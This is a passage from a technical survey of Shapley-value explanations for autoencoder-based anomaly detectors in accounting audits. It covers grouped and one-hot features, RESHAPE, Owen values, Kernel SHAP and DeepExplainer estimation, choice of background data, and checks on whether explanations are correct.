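In realistic data, impossible hybrids soon outnumber possible ones. If the background record comes from a different department and columns are added in random order up to a random point, there is a one-in-three chance that exactly one of the two relevant columns has been added, so the hybrid has two departments or none. If the two records differ in ten categorical fields, only about one hybrid in ten has exactly one value for every field.

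Joint players avoid this because each field's columns always come from the same record. They still produce unusual combinations, such as a large order from department A, but these can occur in real data. A detector never has to score a real order from two departments, and its training gives no reason to trust the score it would give one.

### The case against adding up

Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, call the usual practice of adding up the columns' Shapley values "generally not justified and false". They argue from a principle of invariance, that the explanation of a variable should not depend on how it is coded. Continuous variables satisfy this principle automatically under the conditional rule. For example, a variable's Shapley value is the same whether the model receives the amount or its logarithm, as long as the two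 models give the same predictions. One-hot coding breaks the principle because it changes the number of players.

Their remedy is to give a set of columns C a value of its own:

$$\phi_C=\frac{1}{p-|C|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{p-|C|}\binom{p-|C|}{k}^{-1}\sum_{\substack{S\cap C=\varnothing\\|S|=k}}\big(v(S\cup C)-v(S)\big).$$

This is the ordinary Shapley formula with C treated as one player among p − |C| + 1, where p is the total number of columns. For a model with one numerical and one categorical variable, Amoukou and colleagues prove that $\phi_C$ equals the Shapley value the categorical variable would have had without encoding. The proof needs the encoded model to have some output for impossible combinations, and they set that output to zero.

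They also show that the difference can be large. In a simulated linear model with one three-valued category and three numerical variables, the category's summed value changed sign depending on whether they used one-hot coding or left out one of the columns. It often had the opposite sign from the true value. The numerical variables' values changed too, because all the values have to add up to the same total.

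For a more realistic test, they trained a random forest on four categorical fields from census data: marital status, type of employer, race and education. The two methods ranked the fields differently in 10% of 5,000 cases, and education looked important only when they added up the Shapley values of its columns. Their earlier paper, *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (2021), explains that these values came from an algorithm in the SHAP library, which it criticises as inaccurate. The 10% is therefore a rough guide to how often users of that library would see the two rankings differ.

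The sum correctly answers a question about columns but not one about education, which is nearly always the question. The formula for $\phi_C$ also has a limitation, because it joins one field's columns and leaves all the others separate. Suppose a dividend of 1 needs two columns from each of two fields. Applied to each field in turn, the formula gives each field 1/3, so the values total 2/3 instead of 1. To make them add up to 1, one has to join the columns of every field at the same time.

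### groupShapley

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, do exactly that. They divide all the features into g groups and apply the Shapley formula to the groups:

$$\phi_G=\sum_{R\not\ni G}\frac{|R|!\,(g-|R|-1)!}{g!}\,\big(v(R\cup G)-v(R)\big).$$

R runs over sets of other groups, |R| is the number of groups in R, and v(R) is the value when every feature in those groups is known. The results are Shapley values, so the usual axioms hold for groups. The method also needs little computation when there are few groups. Sorting 50 features into five groups cuts the number of terms in the formula by a factor of more than 10¹³.

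Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping one-hot columns as one application, but they don't test it. They focus mainly on groups of related features, such as all the features that describe a neighbourhood in a house-price model. They prove that adding up the Shapley values of a group's features gives the same result as their group formula if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. Each group's value is then v(G) − v(∅).

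These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the share formula shows. In simulations with ten normally distributed features and the conditional rule, the gap between the two methods for a linear model grew with the correlation between features. Adding products of two features from different groups did not widen the gap. This is expected because a product of two independent features creates no dividend on any set of more than two features.

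One simulation does not fit, because it showed a large gap even when all features were independent. Its model had terms such as ab², which again link two features from different groups. Each term involves only two features, so the exact gap is zero. The likely cause is sampling error, because Jullum and colleagues estimated each expectation from 1,000 random draws and such terms vary a great deal.

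They see no reason to prefer adding up the columns' Shapley values, which takes longer and does not produce proper Shapley values for the groups. This seems right for one-hot columns, and the impossible records are another reason to treat each group as a joint player.

### RESHAPE and its attribute errors

RESHAPE, a 2022 method that Müller and colleagues designed for auditors, explains the error of one attribute of a journal entry at a time. They chose this level because they thought existing explanations gave auditors either too little detail, by dividing the entry's total error, or far too much, by explaining each encoded column.

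An attribute's error is the sum of the errors of its columns. If attribute a has columns $o_1,\dots,o_K$, then

$$L(a,\hat a)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}L(o_k,\hat o_k).$$

The method has three steps.

1. Rank the attributes by their errors and keep the worst few.
2. For each of these, run SHAP with the attribute's error as the payoff, which gives every attribute a value for its effect on that error.
3. Sort the attributes into those that contributed to the error and those that offset it.

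The payoff distinguishes RESHAPE from Antwarg and colleagues' method, which divides the reconstructed value. A positive value in RESHAPE simply means that the attribute raised the error, so the sign rule is not needed. (The wording of step 3 in the paper agrees with this, but the inequality signs printed beside it are the wrong way round.)

For the flagged order, with the two attributes as joint players, the calculation gives a small table:

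| Input | Error of amount | Error of department | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| amount | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| department | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The department comes first in step 1 because its error is 2 and the amount's is 1, even though the network got both completely wrong. Under squared error, a wrong category has an error of 2, since one column should have been 1 and another should have been 0, while a number scaled between 0 and 1 can have an error of at most 1. The ranking is therefore biased towards categorical fields. One way to correct this would be to divide each attribute's error by its average error on normal records.

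RESHAPE groups columns on both the input and output sides, but defines the grouping precisely only for outputs. For outputs, adding up before or after the Shapley calculation gives the same result because Shapley values are additive. For inputs, the choice matters, and Müller and colleagues do not say how they combine an attribute's columns into a single value. They could have added up the columns' Shapley values or treated the columns as one joint player. Anyone reproducing the method has to choose, and joint players are the better choice for the reasons above.

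Joint players would also make the calculation much smaller. One of their datasets has 11 attributes, so there are only 2,048 possible sets of known attributes. With the 250 background records they used, an analyst could compute the exact Shapley values for all 11 errors in a total of 512,000 runs of the network.

### How Müller and colleagues tested RESHAPE

They used three datasets:

- 2.09 million artificial records with 20 yes-or-no fields, 15 of them random and five computed from others, including 75,000 anomalies.
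- 533,091 artificial journal entries that imitate a company's accounting system, with seven categorical and two numerical fields coded as 704 columns. They inserted 280 anomalies.
- 238,894 real payments by the city of Philadelphia, with ten categorical fields and one numerical field, and 300 inserted anomalies. The paper puts the number of columns at 8,565 in the text and 6,358 in the description of the network.

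They compared RESHAPE with a random ordering, with SHAP applied to the record's total error, and with Antwarg and colleagues' component-level method. They checked whether each explanation ranked the right fields highly, stayed the same when they repeated the calculation, and ignored a field that contained only noise.

In the yes-or-no data, they broke known relations, such as a field that should be the logical AND of two others. RESHAPE and the component-level method both ranked one of the three fields first every time, with a mean reciprocal rank of 1.00, compared with 0.93 for the total error. The two methods differed in which field they ranked first. For the AND relation, the component-level method scored 0.98 for the two source fields and 0.17 for the field computed from them, while RESHAPE scored 0.61 and 0.86.

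This comparison reflects the choice of payoff, not the effect of grouping, because every field in that dataset has only one column. Antwarg and colleagues leave a field out of its own explanation, so a badly reconstructed field would, by design, be missing from the list that explains it. An auditor would see it in that list's heading instead.

The next table shows the results on the two accounting datasets. Müller and colleagues checked whether the altered field was among the top n fields for each n and measured the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. They used the mean reciprocal rank for the noise field, where lower is better.

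| Method | Altered field, journal entries | Altered field, payments | Noise field, journal entries | Noise field, payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 4.11 ± 2.04 | 5.15 ± 2.91 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Total error | 5.25 ± 2.50 | 6.21 ± 2.78 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Antwarg and colleagues | 2.94 ± 2.26 | 3.41 ± 2.96 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| RESHAPE | 6.61 ± 1.15 | 7.37 ± 2.92 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

RESHAPE found the altered field most reliably, though the figures come from only 20 anomalies per dataset. Its lead over the total error on the payment data is 1.16, less than half the spread in either score. The total error was slightly better at ignoring noise. In the remaining tests, which the paper reports as graphs, both methods identified fields whose correction quickly lowered the anomaly score, and RESHAPE was the most consistent about which field it ranked first.

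The component-level method did worse than a random order at finding the altered field. Müller and colleagues explain that the other fields held no information about a randomly chosen value, so the network could not use them to reconstruct it. That would account for a result near chance, but a result below chance suggests that the method again kept the altered field out of its own explanation.

A more serious problem is that, in the tests for the altered field, the score reduction and the consistency, each anomaly had a single value that occurred nowhere else in the data. Müller and colleagues did not test local anomalies, the unusual combinations of values linked to fraud, on either accounting dataset.

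A field with an unprecedented value will usually have the largest reconstruction error. RESHAPE ranks the attributes by this error in step 1, before it computes any Shapley values, but the comparison does not include that ranking as a separate method. We therefore can't tell how much the Shapley values added.

Müller and colleagues conclude that RESHAPE is the most versatile of the methods they compared. Their results support this because RESHAPE came first or second in nearly every test. The results are less direct evidence that attributes are a better unit than columns, because the methods differ in their payoffs as well as their units.

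### Groups within groups

A joint player receives a single value, which doesn't show how much each member contributed. That is enough for the columns of one department field, but an analyst may also want to group whole attributes, for example into who posted an entry and what it was for, and still see each attribute's contribution. The Owen value, which Owen introduced in 1977, divides the credit among the groups first and then within each group. Rozemberczki and colleagues describe it as the Shapley value restricted to orders of arrival in which the members of each group arrive consecutively.

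For a player i in group G, the formula is

$$\Omega_i=\sum_{R\not\ni G}\ \sum_{K\subseteq G\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|R|!\,(g-|R|-1)!}{g!}\cdot\frac{|K|!\,(|G|-|K|-1)!}{|G|!}\,\big(v(R\cup K\cup\{i\})-v(R\cup K)\big).$$

The first sum covers sets of other groups, each included whole, and the second covers the members of i's own group who arrived earlier. *ShapBPT* (2026) gives an example with six players in the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}. Player 1's Owen value needs eight marginal contributions, compared with 32 for the ordinary Shapley value. The eight come from four sets of other groups, each with or without player 2.

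The groups with members in T share the dividend $c_T$ equally, and those members then share their group's part equally. In the alarm example, the amount gets 1/2 and the department columns get 1/4 each. The members' values always add up to the value of the joint player. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) uses this property for networks that learn from sequences of events. It treats each event as a group of features whose Owen values add up to the event's Shapley value, so a reader can start with the events and then examine the features of only the important ones.

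Grouping also suits fraud detection. In an example from *Dimensions of Power* (2026), several features belong to the same channel of evidence. The Owen value first divides the credit among the channels, so no channel gets extra credit merely because it is measured in more ways.

The Owen value still doesn't solve the problem of impossible records, because dividing the department's share involves cases where dA is known but dB is not. The sensible approach is to treat the columns of each attribute as one joint player and apply the Owen value to groups of attributes. For more than two levels, Rozemberczki and colleagues point to the Winter value of 1989, which extends the Owen value to groups nested inside larger groups.

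*Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) compares two values for grouped players, the Owen value and the related Banzhaf–Owen value. The Banzhaf–Owen value does not satisfy efficiency, meaning that its shares need not sum to the total, so it is less suitable for dividing an error.

### Time windows and image regions

The same methods work for any inputs that belong together. Oswal and colleagues' detector for the water-treatment plant reads 51 signals over 12 time steps. Grouping the readings by signal gives 51 players and shows which signals mattered, while grouping them by time step gives 12 players and shows which time steps mattered. In general, neither explanation determines the other.

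The choice also affects which hybrids the network receives. If a signal's whole window comes from one background record, the signal rises and falls plausibly but may not fit the other signals. If a single time step comes from the background, the signals fit one another at that step but may jump just before and after it. Jullum and colleagues suggest a middle course of cutting long series into chunks and treating each chunk as a group.

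An analyst can group the outputs differently from the inputs. For example, they could add up the reconstruction errors for each time step and divide each of these 12 totals among the 51 signals. That gives 612 values, compared with 374,544 for an explanation that keeps every input and output reading separate.

For images, the groups are regions. Recent work mostly uses a hierarchy that divides the image into regions, then smaller regions, and so on down to single pixels. *ShapBPT* credits the SHAP library's Partition Explainer with introducing this use of Owen values, and builds its own hierarchy from the content of the image. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) also uses regions with a recognisable meaning.

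Speed is a major reason to group features. Computing the exact Shapley value of one feature out of 50 involves 2⁴⁹ sets of other features, or about 560 trillion. According to *O-Shap*, the computation time of its hierarchical version typically grows between the square and the cube of the number of features. This version is faster because it considers far fewer combinations, so its result is an Owen value for that particular hierarchy and can differ from the ordinary Shapley value.

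### What a group can hide

Effects inside a group can cancel. In an earlier example, two inputs had shares of 1.5 and −0.5 in an error of 1. If they form one group, the group gets 1, which hides that one input was offsetting the other. For the flagged order, a single group containing both the amount and the department would get the whole error of 3, and the auditor would learn only that the order is unusual.

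In a car-insurance example, Jullum and colleagues explained a model's predictions of whether a customer would make a claim from 23 features in three groups: personal information, track record and the car. One customer was a single mother who drove 27 miles to work and had four children, two of whom also drove. Personal information raised her predicted risk the most. Jullum and colleagues find this unsurprising given the long drive and the young drivers. But the group also contains her income, job, education, gender and marital status, so its value cannot show which of its features the model relied on.

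The choice of groups matters when someone has a right to an explanation. Filom and colleagues note that lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. If a lender reports a group as broad as "personal information" as the main factor, the applicant can't tell which attributes in it affected the decision.

With joint players, the way we group some fields can change the values of others. Suppose a dividend of 1 requires the amount, the department and the clerk who entered the order. As separate players, they get 1/3 each. Merging the department and the clerk into an "origin" group raises the amount's share to 1/2, while merging the amount and the department instead raises the clerk's share to 1/2. Someone who wanted the clerk to look less important could keep all three separate or put the clerk into a group.

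An advantage of summing Shapley values within groups is that merging two fields never changes the value of a third. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) calls such sums "trivial" group explainers because the groups play no part in calculating the individual values. That may be a good reason to use them for groups of whole attributes, where the boundaries are a matter of judgement. For a one-hot field, the encoding already determines which columns belong together.

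An algorithm can also choose the groups. Filom and colleagues group features by how strongly they depend on one another in the data. *Shapley Sets* (2023) instead searches for groups whose effects on the function are separate from one another. If it finds them, no dividend spans more than one group, so summing the columns' Shapley values within a group gives the same result as treating the group as a single player. But these groups may not match anything an auditor would recognise. Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard for grouping, and suggest explaining the same prediction with several different groupings. If a field's importance depends heavily on the grouping, it probably interacts with other fields, and an auditor should examine them together.

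## Computing the values and choosing the background data

Twenty attributes form about a million sets, which a computer can work through. A thousand encoded columns form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets, so an analyst has to estimate the columns' Shapley values from a sample of those sets. Under the marginal rule, finding v(S) for one set takes one run of the network for every background record. The total number of runs is therefore roughly the number of sampled sets times the number of background records.

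### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP turns the calculation into a regression. It looks for one number per player, such that the numbers of the players in a set add up as closely as possible to what that set contributes:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{\varnothing\neq S\subsetneq N}\mu(S)\Big(v(\varnothing)+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i-v(S)\Big)^2,\qquad \mu(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

subject to the condition that all the values add up to v(N) − v(∅). Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the best fit over all sets gives exactly the Shapley values. The weights favour very small and very large sets, which show most clearly what one player adds alone or takes away by leaving.

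In practice, the method draws k sets with probabilities proportional to μ(S) and fits the regression to those. With 1,000 columns, it is about 250 times as likely to draw a set of one column as a set of 500. If we write each set as a vector z with a 1 for every member and a 0 for every other player, the solution is

$$\hat\phi=A^{-1}(b-\lambda\mathbf 1),\qquad A=\frac1k\sum_{t=1}^{k} z_tz_t^{\top},\qquad b=\frac1k\sum_{t=1}^{k} z_t\,\big(v(z_t)-v(\varnothing)\big),$$

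where **1** is a vector of ones and the number λ makes the values add up correctly.

Kernel SHAP needs only the network's outputs, so it works with any model. Its main assumption is in how it defines v(S). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that Kernel SHAP uses the marginal rule for this by default.

Two sampled sets are enough to compute the Shapley values for the flagged order's total error, with both normal orders as the background. The amount alone gives 1.5 and dA alone gives 0.5. The total is 3, so dB must get 1. This works because the columns have no joint effects in that game. *Shapley Values* (2025) gives the general result that, for such games, the estimate is exact once the sampled sets supply n − 1 independent equations.

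When a game has joint effects, as most do, the estimate depends on which sets the method happens to draw. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, found that almost all of the error is random variation. Halving the typical error takes about four times as many sets. They also found that drawing every set together with its complement, the set of all the other players, improves the estimate with little extra computation. On four datasets, this cut the number of samples needed by a factor of nine on average.

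Pairing each set with its complement removes the sampling error caused by joint dividends of two players, because the fit then depends only on the difference v(S) − v(N∖S). If players i and j have a joint dividend c, it contributes c to this difference when S contains both players, −c when S contains neither, and 0 when S contains one. This contribution equals c(zᵢ + zⱼ − 1), which a linear regression can fit perfectly, so each player gets c/2. The squared reconstruction error of a linear autoencoder has dividends only for single columns and pairs, so paired Kernel SHAP finds its Shapley values exactly from n − 1 independent pairs of sets. In a non-linear network, dividends of three or more columns still cause some sampling error.

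Covert and Lee also propose sampling until the largest standard deviation among the estimates is below, say, 1% of the gap between the largest and smallest Shapley values. With many outputs, an analyst could apply this stopping rule only to the outputs that a reviewer will see.

### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling follows the definition of the Shapley value more directly. It draws a random order of the players, starts from the background, and switches the players to the flagged record's values one at a time. Each switch gives one marginal contribution, and each player's contributions are averaged over many orders. Rozemberczki and colleagues trace the method's use for general games to Castro and colleagues in 2009, and describe a variant that follows each order with its reverse.

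Permutation sampling gives an unbiased estimate, and the values from each order add up to v(N) − v(∅). But one order of 1,000 columns requires 1,001 set values, so 4,048 sets are enough for only four orders. With 20 attributes, they are enough for 192. Permutation sampling is therefore a reasonable choice for attributes but a poor one for long lists of columns. Like Kernel SHAP, it works with any network structure.

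Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP needed fewer model runs than an older sampling method to reach similar accuracy. Its advantage was greatest with a penalty that sets small values to zero. Such a penalty suits models that use few of their features, like one of the two they tested, which used only 3 of 100. It is less suitable for one-hot columns, because credit for one field can be spread over many columns.

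### DeepExplainer

DeepExplainer uses the network's internal structure instead of sampling sets. It compares the flagged record with one background record at a time and passes multipliers back from the output to the inputs. A multiplier is a change in output per unit of change in input.

1. For a linear step, the multiplier is the weight.
2. For an activation function g with a single input, it is (g(y) − g(r)) / (y − r), where y is the input for the flagged record and r is the input for the background record.
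3. Multipliers multiply along each path through the network and add up across paths, as in the chain rule of calculus.
4. The estimated Shapley value of input i is its total multiplier times the difference between its two values.

The explainer then averages over the background records. It assumes that the features are independent and that the slope of each activation function does not depend on which other inputs are known. The second assumption holds for a linear network, so the method is exact for the order network's reconstructed values.

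DeepExplainer can give incorrect Shapley values even for a single non-linear unit. Take the unit max(0, a + 2b − 2), where both inputs are 0 in the background and 1 in the flagged record. The output rises from 0 to 1 only when both inputs are 1, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. The sum inside the unit rises by 3, from −2 to 1, while the output rises by 1, so DeepExplainer's rules use a multiplier of 1/3 and give 1/3 to a and 2/3 to b. These values also add up to 1, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake.

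Squaring is an exception, because the rules still give the correct Shapley values if everything before it is linear. Adding a squared-error layer to a linear autoencoder therefore doesn't make the values wrong.

### One set of runs for every output

An autoencoder returns all of its output components at once for each hybrid record. If we keep them all, b in the regression becomes a matrix B with one column for each output, while A stays the same because it depends only on which sets we drew. We again apply A⁻¹ to each column, with a separate λ for each output. Covert and Lee treat games with a single payoff, but their method extends directly to multiple outputs because the estimate is linear in v.

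With 1,000 players, solving the regression for the first output takes on the order of a billion arithmetic operations, while each further output takes only a few million. Neither requires another run of the network. Permutation sampling also needs no extra runs for further outputs, since each switch gives a marginal contribution for every output.

The analyst can also use the same runs to explain the squared error of each component, the error of each attribute and the total error, without choosing among them in advance. However, the analyst has to calculate the errors for each hybrid before averaging over the background. For the flagged order, v(amount) is 1.5, but averaging the hybrids and their reconstructions first would give 0.75. The runs may not be reusable if the players change, because joint players need sets that keep each attribute's columns together.

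Sharing the sets also makes the estimated values for the component errors add up exactly to the estimated values for the total error. If each component used a new random sample, they would add up only approximately.

Antwarg and colleagues create a new Kernel SHAP explainer for every badly reconstructed component. Their pseudo-code keeps one component of each output and discards the rest, so explaining four components takes four times as many runs as necessary. Sharing runs between components is slightly more complicated when a feature is left out of its own explanation. If we treat that feature as known from the start, we can use only the sets that contain it, about half of the total, and we must give them new weights, but we don't need new runs.

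DeepExplainer does not share work across outputs as easily, because each output needs its own backward pass. With 200 background records, it needs 200 backward passes to explain one total error and 200,000 to explain 1,000 outputs. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so DeepExplainer loses most of its speed advantage if the analyst wants the full matrix.

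### A count for 1,000 columns

Suppose a record has 20 attributes coded as 1,000 columns, and the background has 200 records. By default, Kernel SHAP in the SHAP library evaluates 2,048 sets plus two for each feature. That makes 4,048 sets if each column is a feature and 2,088 if each attribute is. The table leaves out the few runs needed for v(∅) and v(N).

| Players | What is explained | Network evaluations | Shapley values |
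|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 columns | All reconstructed values, shared runs | 809,600 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 columns | All reconstructed values, new runs for each | 809,600,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 columns | Total error | 809,600 | 1,000 |
| 20 attributes | All attribute errors, shared runs | 417,600 | 400 |
| 20 attributes | All attribute errors, every possible set | 209,715,200 | 400 |
| 20 attributes | Total error | 417,600 | 20 |

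The methods in the first and third rows require the same amount of computation, so an analyst who has already explained the total error can get the component-level explanation with almost no extra computation. Computing exact values for all 20 attributes takes about a quarter as much computation as repeating the column calculation for every component.

The computation can run out of memory before its running time becomes a problem. Keeping every hybrid and its reconstruction until the end means storing about 1.6 billion numbers, or 13 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Averaging each set's outputs over the background as soon as they are computed reduces this to about 4 million numbers.

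The default of 4,048 sets is also rather few for 1,000 columns, at about four observations for each unknown. Covert and Lee made methods that explain a model over a whole dataset much faster by matching each sampled set with one randomly drawn record instead of averaging over all the records. The same idea should work for background records, so the same 809,600 evaluations could cover 809,600 randomly drawn sets instead of 4,048.

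### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Recent work tries to reduce or eliminate sampling error. *PolySHAP* (2026) fits joint effects as well as single ones, and reports more accurate Shapley values than Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling. It also offers an explanation of why paired sampling works well, which researchers had understood only in special cases. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) avoids drawing the same set twice. Its results were similar to those of the improved Kernel SHAP in the R package shapr, so users of that package have little reason to switch.

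*Verified SHAP* (2026) calculates exact Shapley values for neural networks and provides guaranteed upper and lower bounds during the calculation. The table compares its running time with that of 100 repeated Kernel SHAP runs, which an analyst might use to measure how much the estimates vary.

| Dataset | Exact values, Verified SHAP | 100 runs of Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 25 s | 346 s |
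| Default | 133 s | 123 s |
| Auto | 316 s | 351 s |

A single Kernel SHAP run was much faster than the exact method but provided no error estimate. Even with the largest sample sizes that fitted in memory, Kernel SHAP did not reach the exact method's accuracy. The exact method did not finish for the dataset with 2²⁷ possible sets, but it produced fairly narrow bounds in 322 seconds. It is therefore promising for problems with about 20 players but far from feasible for 1,000 columns.

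None of this work makes special use of vector outputs. Biccari and colleagues list as an open problem whether correlations between outputs could reduce the sampling error further.

### What the library returns

For a model with several outputs, the SHAP library returns an array whose axes are records, input features and outputs, in that order. Before version 0.45.0, it returned a list with one array for each output, so an index k that selected output k in older code selects record k in current versions. SHAP's *Release notes* date version 0.51.0 to 4 March 2026, and version 0.52.0 has followed.

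Another easy mistake with autoencoders is to confuse the last two axes, which causes no error message because there are as many outputs as inputs. A reader would then mistake the effect of the amount on the department for the effect of the department on the amount. A quick check is to add up the values over the input axis. For each output, the sum should equal the reconstruction minus the baseline.

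Since version 0.47.0, Kernel SHAP in the library also keeps only ten features by default. For a record with 1,000 columns, at least 990 get a value of zero, and the values of the other ten must add up to the whole difference from the baseline. The ten can differ from one output to another. When they do, the regressions no longer share the same matrix, and the component explanations may not add up. It is therefore better to turn this selection off when summing columns or comparing levels of detail.

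DeepExplainer's ranked_outputs option limits the explanation to the top few outputs, ranked by value. In a plain autoencoder, these are the largest reconstructed values, not the worst reconstructions. To explain the worst reconstructions, the analyst has to give DeepExplainer a network whose outputs are the component errors.

### The background decides the answer

The calculations so far have compared the flagged order, a large order from A, with both kinds of normal order. Comparing it with only one of them changes the explanation of its total error completely:

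| Background | amount | dA | dB | Department, as joint player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small order from A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large order from B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Both | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Compared with the normal order from A, this order differs only in its amount, so the amount gets the whole error. Compared with the normal order from B, it differs only in its department, so the department gets all of it. All three rows are correct. The first explains why this order is odd for department A, the second why it is odd for a large order, and the third why it is odd compared with normal orders in general.

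The last row is the average of the other two. This always holds under the marginal rule, because averaging over background records is linear. An analyst who stores the set values separately for each background record can therefore switch to a different subset of those records later without running the network again. For the total error in the example with 1,000 columns, this requires storing only 809,600 numbers.

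**All normal records** are the natural background when a reviewer asks why the detector picked this record out of the whole dataset. A random sample of them is usually enough. According to SHAP's documentation for DeepExplainer, 100 records give a good estimate of the average and 1,000 give a very good one. Biccari and colleagues used 100. But 100 records can't represent 400 departments, and a larger background removed the seven mismatches in Antwarg and colleagues' test. Repeating the calculation with a second sample is a sensible way to check whether the leading attributes stay the same.

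An auditor who already knows that an order came from department A may want to compare it only with a peer group of A's other orders. The department attribute then gets a Shapley value of zero because it is the same in every order. Whoever defines the peer group therefore decides which attributes can't receive any credit. A small group may also contain too few normal records to show how its orders usually vary.

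**The nearest normal neighbours** show which small differences separate the flagged record from normal ones. They also worked better with Kernel SHAP than cluster centres did in Takeishi and Kawahara's tests. However, which neighbours are nearest depends on how the attributes are coded. The flagged order differs from the normal order from A only in the amount, which is one column. It differs from the normal order from B only in the department, which counts as two columns under one-hot coding. With one neighbour, the amount would therefore get all the credit. If attributes were counted instead of columns, the two normal orders would be equally near.

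The library's documentation suggests saving time on larger problems by using a single reference record or summarising the data by cluster centres. Cluster centres can be poor choices for categorical data. For example, the centre of the two normal orders is half from A and half from B. Rounding each column doesn't always help, because a cluster spread evenly over ten departments rounds to no department. Using real records as the background data avoids this problem.

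The background should also contain as few anomalies as possible. Adding the flagged order to the two normal ones raises the baseline from 0 to 1 and lowers the values for amount and department from 1.5 to 1 each. Repeated fraud in the background could likewise lower the values for similar fraudulent orders.

### Marginal or conditional sampling

A background record supplies values for the unknown features, but the analyst must still decide whether those values should depend on the known features (the conditional rule) or not (the marginal rule). If the features are independent and the model is linear, Lundberg and Lee also allow replacing each unknown feature with its average, which needs only one model run per set.

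The marginal rule is practical because it needs only a list of records. However, it creates odd hybrid records, and this is a weakness because training reduces an autoencoder's error only on normal records.

Suppose we replace amount' = dB with amount' = 1 − dA in the order network. The two networks return the same output for every real order, because a real order has exactly one department. But they differ on the impossible orders, with both departments or neither, that arise when dA and dB are separate players. Against the large order from B, the Shapley values are 1 for dA and 2 for dB in the original network, but 2 for dA and 1 for dB in the new one. The ranking of the two columns therefore depends entirely on how the networks treat orders that can't exist. If the two columns are treated as one player, that player gets 3 in both networks.

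Joint players prevent impossible categories, but they still allow unrealistic combinations of values. A record with 20 attributes can take its supplier from one order and its currency, tax code and delivery country from another. If the network reconstructs such mixtures badly, the explanation will partly describe errors that the flagged record doesn't have.

The conditional rule avoids such mixtures but, as Takeishi and Kawahara object, it still fills the gaps in an abnormal record from a distribution learned on normal ones. For example, if orders also recorded which clerk entered them, no normal order would show who usually enters large orders from A. Except in special cases such as Takeishi's PCA, the rule also requires estimating a distribution for every sampled set, and a mistake in that estimate would be hard to distinguish from a property of the detector.

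For most autoencoders, the marginal rule with attributes as joint players is the more practical choice. The analyst can reduce the number of strange hybrids by using a peer group or near neighbours as the background, though this also changes the question being answered. Checking the hybrids with the largest errors is also useful. If many of them have a higher error than the flagged record, the explanation depends heavily on inputs unlike those the network was trained on.

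## Checking whether an explanation is right

An explanation can fail because the Shapley values are wrong for the network, due to a coding mistake or too few samples, or because they describe the network correctly but don't show what is odd about the record. Calculation mistakes take less work to find, so it makes sense to look for them first.

### Adding up the values

For any target, the Shapley values should add up to the record's output minus the baseline, to within rounding error. If they don't, the usual causes are a baseline from a different background, a mix-up between probabilities and log-odds, a missing feature, or swapped axes. In the order network's matrix, for example, the values for the reconstructed amount add up to −0.5, as they should. Reading the matrix with inputs and outputs swapped would give 0.

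An explanation can pass this check even when its individual values are wrong. Kernel SHAP constrains its regression to give the correct total, so the total is right however few sets it draws. DeepExplainer's wrong values for a single non-linear unit also had the right total.

A stricter check is to compute exact Shapley values for a few records by going through every set of attributes. Ten attributes have only 1,024 sets. Estimates made by sampling sets should differ from the exact values by no more than their sampling error. DeepExplainer doesn't sample sets, so if it uses the same background data as the exact calculation, any difference beyond rounding is a bias that more computation won't remove.

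### Comparing levels of detail

An input's Shapley values for the separate component errors should add up to its Shapley value for the total error. If the calculations use the same runs, the sum should match the value for the total error to within rounding. If each calculation uses its own random sample, an analyst can repeat the procedure several times and check that the average gap between the two is no larger than chance would produce.

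This check catches mistakes in grouping and indexing, such as a department column assigned to the wrong attribute on the output side. It works only for reconstruction errors, not for reconstructed values.

On the input side, the sum of the Shapley values of an attribute's columns can differ from the attribute's value as a joint player, even when the code is correct. But the two must agree for a linear autoencoder's squared error under the marginal rule, so a small linear autoencoder is a convenient test case for new code.

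Agreement between levels is weak evidence that an explanation is right when the levels are computed from the same model runs, because they then contain the same errors. If the background data is full of old frauds, every level will understate the feature contributions for similar frauds by consistent amounts.

### New seeds and another background

The next step is to check whether the list a reviewer sees would change when the explanation is repeated, first with, say, ten random seeds and a fixed background, and then with ten fresh samples of background records. A reasonable criterion is that the gap between two neighbouring attributes should be at least twice the standard deviation of that gap across the repeats. Otherwise, the report to the reviewer should show them as tied.

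When the background is a random sample of normal orders, the flagged order's amount gets a value of 3 times the share of background records that come from A. The standard deviation of this value is about 0.47 with 10 background records and 0.15 with 100. So even with 100 records, one run might give 1.65 to the amount and 1.35 to the department, and the next run the reverse, although the two attributes are exactly tied.

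Seeds and backgrounds need separate tests because the variation they cause has different remedies. Sampling more sets reduces variation between seeds, but only a larger background reduces variation between backgrounds. Switching to a peer group is not part of this test because it should change the values.

*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) identifies stability as a gap in work on SHAP and autoencoders, and proposes focusing the explanation on data highly relevant to the anomaly. That may well produce better comparisons, but stability alone can't show that it does, because explanations that use one fixed record as the background are the same every time, however one-sided they are.

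### Planting anomalies

The checks so far do not test whether the explanation finds the cause. Testing this requires records with known faults, which analysts usually create by altering normal records.

Altered fields are too easy to find if their new values occur nowhere else in the data, as in RESHAPE's accounting tests. A harder and more useful test copies a field's value from one normal record into another, so that every value is common and only the combination is unusual.

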